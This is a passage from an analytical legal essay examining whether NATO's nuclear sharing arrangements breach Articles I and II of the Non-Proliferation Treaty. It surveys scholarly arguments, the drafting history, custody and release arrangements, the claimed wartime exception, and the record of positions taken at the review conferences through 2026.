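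Opponents of nuclear sharing have a good case that joint planning counts as a transfer. The allies wanted the planning group because it would give them influence, and NATO writes that the allies keep "political control" of its nuclear decisions. Article I also bans handing over control "indirectly", which seems to cover influence through a committee.

An ally may also be able to block a launch from its territory with its own key, under what Hayashi describes as a dual-key system. The agreements are classified, so she presents this as an assumption that is "plausible enough, if not provable". Colangelo, who thinks nuclear sharing is lawful, finds it hard to see how such a veto would not be "some degree of control".

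Hayashi follows the historian Mohamed Shaker in treating the second key as an exercise of territorial sovereignty. Colangelo calls this defence "rather anemic" because states can sign away rights over their territory, but that does not show that Belgium has signed away this one. Restraining the use of nuclear weapons also does not always mean controlling them. A country that refused to let American bombers cross its airspace would be restraining the use of nuclear weapons, but nobody would say it had acquired control over them. The treaty is meant to limit how many states can start a nuclear war, so there is little reason for it to forbid another state from having the power to stop one.

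The claim that allies have "directing influence" is harder to dismiss, since the planning group's members help decide the alliance's policy. Supporters answer that each ally is one of many members and that the president can ignore them all.

The 1965 Soviet draft provides a better answer. It banned both transferring weapons to the "ownership or control" of others and letting others participate in that control. If taking part in decisions amounted to control, the second ban would have been largely unnecessary. The final text bans only the transfer of control, and every delegation in Geneva could compare the two versions. This suggests that "control" in the NPT means the power to decide, though the drafters could have made that much clearer.

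Hood reads the record differently. The non-aligned states had objected strongly to any role for non-nuclear states in nuclear decisions, but they did not raise the point after the joint text appeared in August 1967. She infers that they thought the new wording ruled out such a role. But NATO had announced the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, and Alberque adds in a 2025 paper that the ministers' first meeting, in April 1967, came with press releases and briefings. Delegates who knew of the group and thought the draft prohibited it would surely have asked whether it had to close. Their silence fits better with having given up on the objection, though neither explanation is certain.

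### China's report and the reply

The fullest recent case against nuclear sharing is a report by two Chinese organisations, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the China Institute of Nuclear Industry Strategy. They presented it in Geneva on 26 July 2024, at a side event during a preparatory meeting for the next NPT review conference. It was not formally a government paper, but the Chinese delegation attended the event. In Beijing the same day, a foreign ministry spokesperson who was asked about the report urged the countries concerned to end nuclear sharing and not to copy it in the Asia-Pacific, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to abolish 'nuclear sharing' arrangement* (2024).

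Alberque wrote his 2025 paper for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, as a point-by-point reply. He is a hostile reader and a former NATO official, but he gives page references for most of the five arguments he finds in the report:

1. Nuclear sharing, including stationing and peacetime help that prepares allies to deliver the weapons, is a "special form" of proliferation that violates Articles I and II.
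2. It gets no exemption for being older than the treaty.
3. Many countries, including some NATO members, did not know about the arrangements during the negotiations, and few knew that the United States would call them lawful.
4. The treaty still binds in wartime, so allies may not handle the weapons then.
5. The arrangements are out of date and undermine the treaty.

Alberque's reply to the first argument, about the meaning of the treaty, is thin. He calls the claim about stationing false "on its face" because the weapons stay under American control, and points out that the Soviet Union also stationed weapons abroad. He does not discuss the two meanings of "transfer" or the ban on assistance. The better replies come from the drafting record, much of which he set out in 2017.

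On the second argument, the Chinese report is right about the law, since a new treaty can apply to a practice that continues after it takes effect, but Alberque says the United States has never claimed otherwise. The United States cites the age of nuclear sharing to show that the negotiators knew about it and worded the treaty around it.

Alberque's strongest argument is against the claim that some NATO members did not know about the arrangements. The allies jointly agreed public statements on them for years. In October 1962 the German magazine Der Spiegel described how they would work in a total war and listed the weapons with their ranges and yields. Alberque also weakens the evidence about Sweden. Jan Prawitz, the Swedish official who said that his country had signed the treaty without knowing the American position, did not attend the negotiations. He had also written elsewhere that Sweden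 gave up its own weapons programme partly because it thought NATO's nuclear guarantee covered it.

This does not prove that Sweden knew about the 1967 US interpretations, because a government can count on American protection without knowing that Washington thinks the treaty lapses in war. Alberque also says that the Americans gave their four answers to the other members of the Geneva committee. That is a wider group than the "key delegations" Shaker mentions, although Alberque cites Shaker for the claim.

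Alberque also shows that the Chinese report copies footnotes, including their mistakes, from a 2000 report by Nassauer and others. For example, both cite the wrong volume of the American diplomatic papers for Katzenbach's letter. The copying is a good reason to check the Chinese report's historical claims, but it does not affect the report's argument about the text.

He answers the last point by saying that the treaty has survived. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995 although several had questioned nuclear sharing, and no state has left over the issue. This shows that members have tolerated the arrangements, but not that they agree the arrangements are legal.

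China has not been entirely consistent either. In March 2023, it joined Russia in declaring that nuclear states should withdraw the weapons they had deployed abroad. Four days later, Putin announced that he would station weapons in Belarus. The two countries' joint statement of 2024 dropped this call but criticised NATO's arrangements. Mattelaer (2026), in a paper for a Brussels research centre before the 2026 review conference, similarly argues that Russia's and China's complaints do not match their own behaviour. In July 2026, Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, still accused NATO of ignoring its own "nuclear proliferation activities".

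### What three lawyers conclude

Hood finds that Articles I and II neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid stationing, training or joint planning. She admits she had always read the articles as prohibiting nuclear sharing and did not expect this result. Her method is the most careful of the three, since she works through the text and the records of the full Geneva committee as well as the superpowers' private talks. But under her standard, very little disagreement among the negotiators defeats a common understanding, and she gives a vague remark by Czechoslovakia much the same weight as a specific complaint by India.

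Hayashi finds that the original parties accepted nuclear sharing. She begins with the drafters' intentions and relies mostly on histories of the negotiations. Hood criticises this reliance and the lack of any analysis of the words' ordinary meaning. In Hayashi's account, the non-aligned members knew about NATO's arrangements and chose to leave the matter to the superpowers. She adds that any state that learned of the American interpretation late could have declined to ratify or pleaded an error, and none did. This last point is not very persuasive, because a government that thinks the American reading is wrong has made no error about the treaty and would go on disagreeing.

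Hayashi is more cautious than Hood's summary of her main conclusion, which is that the NPT permits nuclear sharing. She writes that the practice's compatibility with the treaty "could be defended" as a matter of interpretation, and that acceptance of it is "less solid" today than in 1968. She also suggests that treating the dispute as a question of interpretation may be "a poor choice", because the real issue is whether the other parties will continue to tolerate the practice.

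Colangelo's answer is the most confident, and he concludes that nuclear sharing is legal. He accepts that dictionary definitions cannot settle the question and relies mainly on the rule about special meanings. In his view, the United States told Moscow that "transfer" and "control" did not cover NATO's arrangements, and Moscow acquiesced by not objecting. He gives the two countries' views the most weight because they were the principal negotiators.

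But the Vienna Convention requires that "the parties" intended the special meaning. Hayashi had already pointed out that two parties, or one group of them, would not be enough. Colangelo himself quotes a standard under which the special meaning must be "established conclusively". Even if the Soviet Union was bound by its silence, it is hard to see why Mexico should be. Hood mentions a case in which the International Court of Justice did use papers that the US government had sent to the Senate, but the treaty in that case had only two parties, and both relied on the papers.

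Colangelo also overstates the evidence from the Soviet side. He presents the remark about Moscow not being "enthusiastic" about the American interpretations as a Russian admission, but Foster made it to West German diplomats three months before the Soviets received the final answers. In a footnote, Colangelo describes Katzenbach's letter as an exchange between the "Secretary of State of the USSR" and the US defence secretary, although both men were American. Without these two documents, his evidence from the Soviet side is mainly that Moscow stayed silent.

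Colangelo accepts that if NATO's arrangements are legal, so are Russia's with Belarus, provided that Russia keeps ultimate authority over the weapons. He thinks Belarus's announcements go beyond this, and cites President Lukashenko's claim to a personal veto over the weapons' use. But he also accepts that NATO's host states may have a veto, so he would need to explain why a veto gives Belarus control but not them. Lukashenko's other claim, "these are our weapons and we will use them", would be a much better example of a breach if it were true.

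### The disarmament duty

Hood proposes that opponents of nuclear sharing stop arguing about Articles I and II and use Article VI instead. That article requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states must also bring these negotiations to a conclusion. Some scholars think Article VI requires only negotiation. Hood argues that on either view the parties must make real progress over time, because the court has also held that good-faith negotiations must be meaningful, and they are not if a state refuses to consider changing its position.

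This did not oblige NATO to end nuclear sharing in 1970. But Hood argues that if its members had moved steadily towards disarmament since then, they would at least have begun to dismantle the arrangements by now. She considers Russia's deployment to Belarus a step away from disarmament and therefore also a breach.

However, Article VI does not say which weapons must go first, so the United States could negotiate cuts to its long-range missiles and leave the bombs in Europe until last. Hood accepts this in a footnote, but says that the parties would eventually have nothing left to give up except nuclear sharing. This concession greatly weakens her argument, because it makes nuclear sharing unlawful only near the end of disarmament, unless the nuclear states are already in breach for keeping too many weapons of every kind. In that case, the bombs at Büchel are no more unlawful than the missiles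 in North Dakota.

NATO can also claim to have made the start Hood asks for. Colangelo notes that the United States had fewer than 1,000 nuclear warheads abroad by 1993 and fewer than 200 by 2011, compared with about 100 in Europe today. Hood's argument is stronger against new arrangements, such as Russia's in Belarus or a future one in Poland, because a larger nuclear role for more countries is hard to present as progress towards disarmament.

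## When would control pass to an ally, and does the treaty still apply in war?

NATO's legal case is easier to make in peacetime, when the United States keeps custody of the bombs. In a war, NATO plans for Belgian, Dutch, German or Italian pilots to take off with American bombs, which would ordinarily be seen as some kind of transfer. Whether this would break the NPT depends on who controls the bombs after take-off and whether the treaty still binds any state by then.

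### From the vault to the runway

NATO keeps its release procedure secret. Nassauer outlined it in 2000, and NATO's 2022 factsheet adds the political approvals. Some details may have changed since, but a B61 would probably still go through roughly these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who could still stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The bomb lies in its vault under American guard | The United States, by doing nothing |
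| Political approval | The Nuclear Planning Group and the British prime minister agree to the mission | The US president, who need not act on their approval |
| Release | The president authorises the use | The president, by withdrawing the order; the ally, by refusing to fly |
| Unlocking | American soldiers at the base enter the code for the permissive action link | The Americans, by withholding the code; the ally, by refusing to fly |
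| Loading | A crew fits the bomb to the allied aircraft | The Americans, who are still beside the aircraft; the ally, by refusing to fly |
| Take-off | The allied pilot leaves with the bomb | The pilot and his government; the United States only if he obeys its order to return |

Nassauer puts loading before unlocking in one passage and after it in another. The order matters little for control, because either way the bomb is still on the ground with American soldiers next to it.

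It is less clear how much the political approvals count. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, has collected the understandings on nuclear use that British prime ministers obtained from American presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon. Washington wanted these understandings to be loose so that they would not limit its "freedom of action". It also insisted on secrecy, because other European allies might have asked for the same. If America's closest ally could get no more than this, the other members of the planning group probably have no legal veto over the president.

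Host governments do have a practical veto, at least over their own aircraft. If the Belgian government told its air force not to fly, the US president could not make a Belgian pilot take off and would have to use American aircraft or another ally's. Either government can therefore prevent the mission while the bomb is on the ground, but only the United States can make it possible.

Control would pass to the ally at take-off. Even Nassauer finds "no clear contradiction to the NPT" before then, since no ally has the codes and the weapons remain "completely under U.S. command and control". After take-off, no American is on board, and his account describes no way for the Americans to lock the bomb again. (The provider of a hosted AI model, by contrast, can refuse every new request.) The president could order the pilot back, but so could the pilot's own government, and the pilot might not hear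 or obey either order.

### Weak custody before the locks

American control was once less firm. Memoranda from Eisenhower's presidency describe his aim as to "give, to all intents and purposes, control" of the weapons to European allies, while the United States would "retain titular possession only", meaning ownership in little more than name. In August 1960 Eisenhower complained to General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, that Washington was giving its allies an inferior status in nuclear matters. Norstad favoured turning weapons over to NATO as a whole, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. He said the United States could keep custody while NATO "would exercise the essential control", meaning the power to decide on their use. Both men evidently thought a state could keep custody of a weapon without controlling it.

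The official position was stricter. The American proposals of December 1957 for missiles in Europe left the warheads with the supreme commander, acting "solely in his capacity as a U.S. officer", according to Time's *The U.S. brought to the NATO conference table nine "position papers"*. The stockpile agreements that followed made custody an American responsibility, but an internal memorandum, *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements*, acknowledged that they did not define how the United States would exercise control.

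The West German and Italian governments of the 1950s did not ask when or how the weapons on their soil might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. Degtyarev and Semenov report in *Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, another PIR Center chapter, that Italy later asked for a promise of consultation before any use.

Members of the US Congress were more worried. Late in 1960, a group from its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight countries and complained of a "fictional" system of custody. US law then required the United States to keep custody and control of the weapons until hostilities began, and the committee doubted that NATO's alert procedures met this standard. The 1967 US interpretations of the NPT drew the line at a similar point, a decision to go to war.

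In Britain, Royal Air Force crews operated American Thor missiles under a dual-key system. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so in theory neither country could fire without the other. But the American key was on the same base as the British crew, and little would have stopped the crew from taking it.

The most detailed evidence is *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a secret report by a State Department observer who joined Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission officials on a tour of ten sites in Europe that April. At the sites for Jupiter missiles, which the United States had supplied to Italy and Turkey, the warheads were already attached and the crews could launch within fifteen minutes. An American officer in the launch van wore the keys needed to prepare the missiles for firing. An allied officer kept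 a separate firing key in a safe and was to take it out only on an authenticated order from NATO headquarters.

Allied soldiers guarded the gate and the Jupiter missiles. An American air policeman watched the warheads, but he could use his pistol only to protect himself. To take the warheads back, the Americans would have needed the allied crew to lower the missiles. The observer called American custody of the warheads "essentially symbolic", about two years after Washington had described it to the Soviets as "exclusive".

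At a West German air base, armed F-84 fighter-bombers stood on alert inside a fenced area that the Germans controlled. Each aircraft had one American custodian with a pistol, next to a German guard with a machine pistol. The custodian was to use his pistol only to defend his life or if the Germans asked him to. Once the Americans had fitted the bomb, the only remaining step was for the pilot to arm it in the air.

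The observer concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the armed aircraft and missiles without American consent. He considered a rogue pilot less likely than a deliberate allied decision to seize or use a weapon early, during an East–West crisis over which Washington and the ally disagreed. He also noticed a legal problem, because government lawyers had defended the arrangements in August 1961 partly on the ground that Americans controlled access to the weapons, and at these sites they did not. Custody was much better at the army's storage sites, where the warheads were separate from their launchers and American guards could use force to protect them.

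The State Department wanted more say over the programme, so its observer had some reason to stress the problems. But he reports that members from the Atomic Energy Commission also disliked how little the air force expected of its custodians. His description of who stood where is also too specific for bureaucratic rivalry to explain.

He recommended that American custodians become real guards, at least until permissive action links were in place. According to Degtyarev and Semenov, the Kennedy government paused the spread of nuclear weapons to allied forces while it had these locks built in, then resumed it. All American tactical nuclear weapons had the locks by 1976.

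Code locks reduced what an ally could gain by force. Soldiers who overpowered the American officer under a dual-key system had the second key, but with a code lock they have a bomb that will not arm, and Nassauer writes that several wrong attempts at the code make it useless. The 1962 observer thought that a determined crew could eventually reach a Jupiter missile's circuits despite a combination lock. But the lock would give Washington time to react, which it hardly had with a fighter-bomber that could leave in fifteen minutes.

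The claim that the allies have no control over the bombs in peacetime is therefore much stronger today than it would have been in 1962. It may also have been weaker in 1970, when the NPT took effect, than it is now, because the United States had not yet finished installing the locks. Once the Americans have entered the code, the locks no longer limit an ally.

### Does the pilot control the bomb?

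A defender of nuclear sharing could argue that control never passes. The president chooses to release the bomb, and the pilot carries it to a target in the alliance's plans. A driver for a security company could steal the cash in his van, but nobody would say the company had given him control over its money. The British test of 1966 supports this view, since the pilot flies only after a nuclear state has explicitly decided to use the weapon. If this argument is correct, NATO does not need the treaty to lapse in war.

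The comparison fails because the driver works for the company that owns the van, whereas the pilot is an officer in another state's air force. If Belgian ministers and the American president gave him different orders, he would have to choose between them while carrying a live bomb. Nassauer says allied air wings can also help choose the target and the size of the explosion, and he thinks the pilot has control "in the physical sense, as well as in the legal sense".

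The legal half of that claim is open to dispute, since the pilot would have no authority to use the bomb as he or Belgium liked. But Article I also bans transferring the weapon itself, whether or not control goes with it. When the aircraft takes off, the bomb passes from American custody into the possession of a Belgian unit. That is a transfer even in the narrower dictionary sense that defenders of peacetime stationing rely on.

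American officials have not generally denied that control could pass to an ally in war. In 1958 General Loper told the Joint Committee, when explaining the stockpile plan, that the nuclear part of the weapon "is not delivered to them until authorized by the President", so he evidently expected delivery after the president's order. According to Nassauer, a National Security Council staff member wrote in a highly classified 1964 memorandum that the non-nuclear allies would in effect become nuclear powers in wartime. The "unless and until" in the 1967 answer also implies that a transfer may follow a decision to go to war.

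An ally would gain control over only one bomb on one mission, but the NPT has no exception for small or brief transfers. On the most natural reading, the United States would transfer the bomb no later than take-off, and would break Article I if the treaty still applied.

### The American case for a wartime exception

Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the best short defence of the exception in 1966. Degtyarev and Semenov quote him as saying that the treaty was meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and so help avoid nuclear war. He argued that once "general hostilities" have begun, "the point of prevention has been long passed" and the treaty "would not apply". A nuclear power would then be "free to transfer nuclear weapons to an ally" for use in the conflict.

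Fisher's argument concerns the purpose of this treaty, a proper question under the rules of interpretation, and does not claim that war cancels treaties in general. According to Nassauer, Fisher also suggested mentioning war in the preamble so that the United States could later say the treaty had failed in its function. The preamble does mention the need to avert the danger of "such a war", meaning a nuclear war.

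Some evidence also suggests that Moscow saw the matter in a similar way, such as the understanding on general war that Alberque attributes to Rusk and Gromyko. The Soviet Union may have had comparable plans, since Czechoslovak generals later said that their air force had trained to use nuclear weapons. Degtyarev and Semenov mention allegations that Moscow would have given its allies warheads if war had seemed inevitable, but they found no proof that it ever handed any over. The CIA thought such a handover "possible, but unlikely". Whatever Gromyko accepted in private, the same chapter reports that on 27 May 1967, within a month of receiving the American interpretations, Moscow refused to be bound by them.

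The main weakness in Fisher's argument is its timing. NATO has kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, so an allied pilot could take off with a released bomb during a conventional war, while a nuclear one could still be avoided. The preamble's purpose would not yet have failed, and his flight might defeat it. The treaty is also meant to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, which would matter a great deal after a war if some of the bombs had not been used or returned.

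American officials have also described the exception in different ways. The 1967 answer refers only to "a decision" to go to war, whereas Fisher's phrase was "general hostilities". Nassauer reports that when senators asked in 1968 which wars counted, the government answered "general war". The treaty would remain in force during a war between two minor powers, but an East–West conflict would be a general war, in which the treaty would not bind NATO. Nassauer adds that American military strategy defined the term, but NATO did not.

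This answer suited the Cold War, when planners expected any war between the two alliances to become total. It does not settle whether the treaty still applies in a limited war over one border region, in which NATO considers a single nuclear strike as a warning, or in a war against a regional power with chemical weapons. Nassauer raised the possibility of such a regional war in 2000, when NATO was drafting a strategy that he expected to keep a nuclear option against such states. If NATO decides for itself what counts as a general war, its members are free of Articles I and II whenever they judge the situation serious enough. The other parties probably did not mean to agree to that.

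### The case against the exception

Hood finds most of the dispute over Articles I and II impossible to settle, but she concludes that the treaty continues to apply in war and that handing weapons to an ally would break it. She draws on the treaty's text, the general law on war and treaties, and a 1985 conference declaration.

The articles of the treaty do not mention war, and the preamble does not suggest that war would end the obligations. This silence alone doesn't prove much against Fisher, because he argues from the treaty's purpose. Article X is harder for him to answer. It allows a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and explain the events. A major war is the obvious example. Hood infers that the treaty does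 not lapse by itself in a war, and that each state must decide whether to leave.

Three months' notice of withdrawal is useless in a nuclear crisis, but the NATO governments accepted this procedure, and their lawyers knew about the gap. When Leonard Meeker warned against leaving the wartime exception "implicit" without telling the other negotiators, he was assuming that it could also be made explicit. The United States could have asked for a clause on war or a shorter notice period. If only the United States withdrew, Article II would still forbid Belgium to receive the bomb.

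Hood also cites articles on armed conflict and treaties that the International Law Commission adopted in 2011. Under Article 3, a conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. Under Article 5, the ordinary rules of interpretation determine whether a particular treaty can be suspended. The articles are not binding, and they weaken the American position less than Hood suggests. They refute the idea that war alone ends or suspends the NPT, but Fisher claimed that this treaty's purpose ends in a general war, and under Article 5 that question depends on the treaty's text and purpose.

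The American position has another difficulty, which Hood does not discuss. The transfer would be between two allies, who would owe the duty not to make it to every other party to the treaty, including neutral states such as Mexico. War might disrupt a treaty between enemies because they can no longer be expected to cooperate. But although war gives the United States and Belgium a strong motive to break their promise to Mexico, it does not make that promise any harder to keep.

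The 1985 declaration came from a review conference, which the treaty's parties hold every five years. The states present, including the United States, agreed by consensus that strict observance of Articles I and II "remains central" to the shared objective of "preventing under any circumstances the further proliferation of nuclear weapons". Hood treats this as a later agreement between the parties that the two articles apply in wartime. Nassauer credits the wording to a "prudent Swedish delegate", which would fit a Swedish diplomat's later complaint about the wartime exception.

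At the same conference, Peru pointed out that nuclear states had stationed weapons in other countries with the possibility, and sometimes the declared intention, of handing over control in an armed conflict. The delegates therefore knew of the problem, which makes it more likely that "any circumstances" was meant to include war.

The words are a weak basis for a firm agreement. Nassauer paraphrases them as making the treaty binding "including times of war", but the passage Hood quotes does not mention war. The phrase "under any circumstances" describes the proliferation the parties want to prevent, not when the two articles bind. An American lawyer could accept every word and still deny that an ally's wartime use of a released bomb is "further proliferation". Nassauer wanted the 2000 conference to strengthen the wording, which suggests he did not think it had settled the question.

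Hood goes too far when she adds that the drafting record also shows the exception is invalid. She reports earlier in the article that the Geneva committee neither discussed wartime transfers after receiving the joint text nor reached any agreement on them. The record shows that the other negotiators did not consent to the US exception, but not that they agreed to rule it out.

Her conclusion about the law still seems right, mainly because of Article X. It sets out a procedure for a state to withdraw if an emergency makes its obligations intolerable, and the American reading would let NATO skip that procedure. No court is likely to hear the case during a nuclear war, so the conclusion's practical effect is in peacetime, when it strengthens the objection to training allied pilots for such a flight.

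## Have the treaty's members ever accepted the US reading?

The NPT's members have never agreed on nuclear sharing. International law allows the later conduct of a treaty's parties to settle what an unclear clause means, so NATO can argue that the other members, having let nuclear sharing stand for more than fifty years, may have come to accept the American reading, whatever they thought in 1968. But Russia has at different times tolerated nuclear sharing, condemned it and copied it.

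### When later conduct settles a treaty's meaning

Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty can later agree on what a clause means without making another formal treaty. Hood reports that, according to the International Law Commission, a decision by a conference of the parties is enough if it expresses their "agreement in substance" on the interpretation.

The parties can also show their agreement by the way they apply the treaty. Lawyers then look for practice that is "concordant, common and consistent", a standard Hood takes from a 1996 trade ruling. Isolated acts are not enough, and neither is long practice by only some parties, because the practice has to establish the agreement of the parties as a whole. The United States has kept bombs at Kleine Brogel in Belgium for decades, which shows that those two countries think the treaty allows it, but doesn't show that other parties,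 such as Mexico, agree.

Hardly any treaty with 191 members would pass this test if every member had to state its agreement. The law therefore sometimes treats a state's silence as agreement when the circumstances call for an objection. The United States published its interpretations in July 1968, so no government could claim for long that it was unaware of them. The review conferences also regularly give members a chance to complain about how others observe Articles I and II.

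A government may say nothing about the US reading because it has no stake in European defence or does not want to quarrel with Washington, not because it agrees. The conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so a state that lets a sentence pass may still disagree with it. An open objection is much easier to interpret. Strictly, one objector is enough to prevent an agreement of all the parties, though a lawyer might discount an objection that a government made once and never repeated.

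### What the review conferences agreed

Hood reviewed the records of the ten conferences held up to 2022 and found that nuclear sharing never took up much of their time, though a few states kept raising it. The table adds the 2026 conference.

| Year | What the parties agreed | Who objected or raised doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | All parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II | Yugoslavia, about the document as a whole |
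| 1980 | No final text | Morocco; Congo, about foreign bases |
| 1985 | The conference "acknowledged" the parties' own declarations of compliance | Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia |
| 1990 | No final text | North Korea |
| 1995 | Indefinite extension of the treaty, but no final declaration | Philippines, Egypt, Tanzania, Mexico |
| 2000 | Commitment to the two articles reaffirmed | Unknown, as the UN has not published the debates |
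| 2005 | No agreement on substance | Non-Aligned Movement, China |
| 2010 | Commitment to the two articles reaffirmed | Iran, China |
| 2015 | No final text | Iran, Russia |
| 2022 | No final text | Non-Aligned Movement, Russia, China |
| 2026 | No final text | Russia and China in papers; others at preparatory meetings |

NATO's best evidence is the 1975 finding. Both superpowers were openly stationing weapons in other countries at the time, and the American interpretations had been public for almost seven years. Yugoslavia complained that the conference had "failed to reach consensus on any substantive issues" and would have voted against the document if there had been a vote. Hood treats this as a reason for caution, but the complaint was general. Yugoslavia did ask the nuclear states to remove tactical nuclear weapons from foreign territory, but as a first step towards disarmament, which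 is not the same as calling their presence illegal.

The ratification dates are a better reason for caution. Belgium, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had ratified the treaty only that May, and Turkey did not ratify it until 1980. The conference could judge how the United States had observed Article I, which covers transfers to any recipient, but it had almost no record of how the five allies that store American bombs today had observed Article II.

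No later conference made so definite a finding, and the wording that everyone could accept became steadily weaker. Norway proposed a similar sentence at the 1980 conference, which produced no final text. Morocco told that conference that it was difficult not to see the deployment of nuclear weapons in other countries as contrary to Article I. In 1985 the parties only "acknowledged" one another's declarations of compliance, which did not commit them to accepting those declarations as true. In 2000 and 2010 they reaffirmed their commitment to the two articles, which both sides of the dispute could do in good faith.

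Sri Lanka made the plainest objection in 1985. It said that stationing nuclear weapons in non-nuclear allied countries was a transfer, which Article I forbade the nuclear state to make and Article II forbade the ally to receive. Peru objected to the plan to hand over weapons in a war, but said only that it was unclear whether the nuclear states had carried out Article I. Sri Lanka's objection would apply to every American nuclear bomb in Europe. NATO could meet most of Peru's objection without removing the bombs, by giving up the plan for allied pilots to drop them.

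Other governments thought stationing was lawful. Hood finds this assumption in Soviet and Finnish statements at the same conference. In 1990 Venezuela said that the two articles did not "explicitly prohibit" a nuclear state from placing weapons abroad under its own control. Even some opponents of stationing seem to have shared this view. In 1985 Yugoslavia asked the nuclear states to conclude a new treaty to halt such deployments and withdraw the existing weapons. This suggests it thought the NPT did not already require them to, though states sometimes ask for a new commitment because others are ignoring an old one.

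The doubts raised in 1995 deserve more weight because the parties were deciding whether to keep the treaty in force indefinitely. Germany said that nobody had ever transferred nuclear material or know-how to it for military purposes. The Philippines asked the Netherlands whether it was a nuclear or a non-nuclear state. Egypt and Tanzania called Article I unclear, and Tanzania added that stationing would violate it if stationing counted as a transfer. Mexico wanted the matter clarified, but the conference did not clarify it. Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* describes the conference's outcome as "simply three decisions and a resolution".

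NATO often cites the treaty's extension as evidence that the members knew about nuclear sharing and kept the treaty anyway. But the extension left the article unclear, and it would be odd to read Tanzania's vote to keep the treaty as settling its own question in NATO's favour.

From 2005 the objections came from larger groups of states. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which most developing countries belong, said that year that nuclear states "must refrain" from sharing weapons under any security arrangement, but it did not yet accuse them of breaking the treaty. In 2022 Indonesia, speaking for the movement, called nuclear sharing "a clear violation" of Article I by the nuclear states involved and of Article II by their partners. China did not go quite so far. It said the treaty's parties had never "universally and clearly recognized" the practice, wording that is very close to the legal test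 for later conduct, probably on purpose.

Many critics have used milder language. At a preparatory meeting in July 2024, South Africa said that deploying nuclear weapons in non-nuclear states was incompatible with the "spirit and objectives, if not the letter" of the treaty, according to MP-IDSA's *2026 NPT Review Conference*, a survey by an Indian defence institute. Brazil made a similar complaint, and in an April 2025 paper the Non-Aligned Movement wrote that such practices "run contrary to the principles and objectives of the Treaty". Acting against a treaty's spirit does not necessarily breach it, and South Africa came close to conceding that there was no breach. But these statements are still objections, so they do not show consent to the US reading.

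Egypt made a much broader argument in 2023, saying that non-nuclear states under another country's nuclear protection did not fully comply with the treaty either, because the preamble refers to the security of "all peoples" and not only some. By that argument, most NATO members would not fully comply, including those with no nuclear role.

### Russia's change of position

The Soviet Union did not publicly challenge the American interpretations, and by 1985 it was speaking as though stationing were lawful. In 2014, Russia made its first direct accusation that NATO was breaking the treaty. At the review conference the following year, Russia's delegate called NATO's nuclear missions "a blatant violation" of Articles I and II.

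In the European Leadership Network's *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Federica Dall'Arche reports Italy's view that the debate intensified for political reasons after Russia's invasion of Crimea in 2014, and not because of any new legal development. The timing supports this as an explanation of Russia's behaviour, since allied pilots had been training for the nuclear mission for decades. But it does not explain why the Non-Aligned Movement and China were already objecting in 2005.

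NATO could argue that Russia's accusation came too late, because a state that has acquiesced in an interpretation cannot simply abandon it when relations worsen. That argument is weaker if Timerbaev was right that Moscow refused in 1967 to be bound by the American answers. Even if it holds, it would work only against Russia, because the Soviet Union's silence did not amount to acquiescence by other members, such as Sri Lanka.

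Russia then began a similar arrangement with Belarus. In February 2022 Belarus held a referendum that removed the ban on nuclear weapons from its constitution. That August, at the review conference, Russia still said that NATO's exercises with American weapons and non-nuclear allies were "contrary to Articles I and II". On 25 March 2023 President Putin announced he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. Russian personnel began training Belarusians the next month, and in June Putin said the first warheads had arrived. In December President Lukashenko said the deliveries were complete.

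Russia and Belarus have not published a detailed legal defence of their agreement. Putin defended it by saying that the United States had "been doing this for decades", including teaching allied crews to use the weapons. He said Russia and Belarus had agreed to "do the same", "without violating our obligations". This defence works only if the American practice is lawful, but his diplomats had called that practice a breach of the treaty seven months earlier.

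Russia would struggle to reconcile the two positions by accepting stationing and objecting only to NATO's training of non-nuclear forces, because Putin's comparison explicitly covered training and Russia trained the Belarusians as well. The only distinction left would be that Russia might never release warheads to Belarusian crews in a war, but it has not publicly promised to withhold them. Belarus's position is also awkward because it belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which had condemned nuclear sharing as a clear violation only months before.

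NATO governments have not been consistent about Belarus either. In August 2023 Poland's representative, Adam Bugajski, told a preparatory meeting that Russia's deployment there broke its NPT commitments, according to Spotlight Nepal's *Russia Objects To NATO Buildup At NPT Preparatory Meeting* (2023). As Colangelo accepts, the reasoning that permits NATO's nuclear sharing also permits Russia's deployment, unless Belarus has real power over the weapons. Poland has since applied for a role in NATO's nuclear sharing.

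The Russian warheads may not be in Belarus. Reform.news' *NATO Sees No Nuclear Weapons in Belarus* reports that NATO saw none there in June 2026. Their absence would matter a great deal to military planners, but much less to lawyers interested in what Russia thinks the treaty permits. Putin has publicly claimed to be stationing weapons abroad lawfully, and Russia will find it hard to disown that claim even if the storage site is empty.

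By 2026 Russia was stressing security more than law. Its national report to the review conference, as MP-IDSA quotes it, listed nuclear sharing among the factors that harm strategic stability and threaten Russia. The report for 2020 did not mention nuclear sharing. Russia may have dropped the accusation of a breach because of its own nuclear arrangement with Belarus, though it could still repeat the charge outside its national reports.

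### The 2026 review conference

NATO set out its position twice before the debates got going. On 21 April its governing body declared in the *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026) that nuclear sharing had "always been fully consistent with the NPT" and was "key in preventing proliferation". On 30 April a NATO representative told the conference that the arrangements were older than the treaty and had been "well-known" when states negotiated and ratified it, and again in 1995.

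These claims are about what other governments knew. NATO did not say those governments had agreed and, judging by the review conferences, it could not have. It also left out the American argument that the treaty lapses in a general war, which is the hardest part of the case to defend to the other parties.

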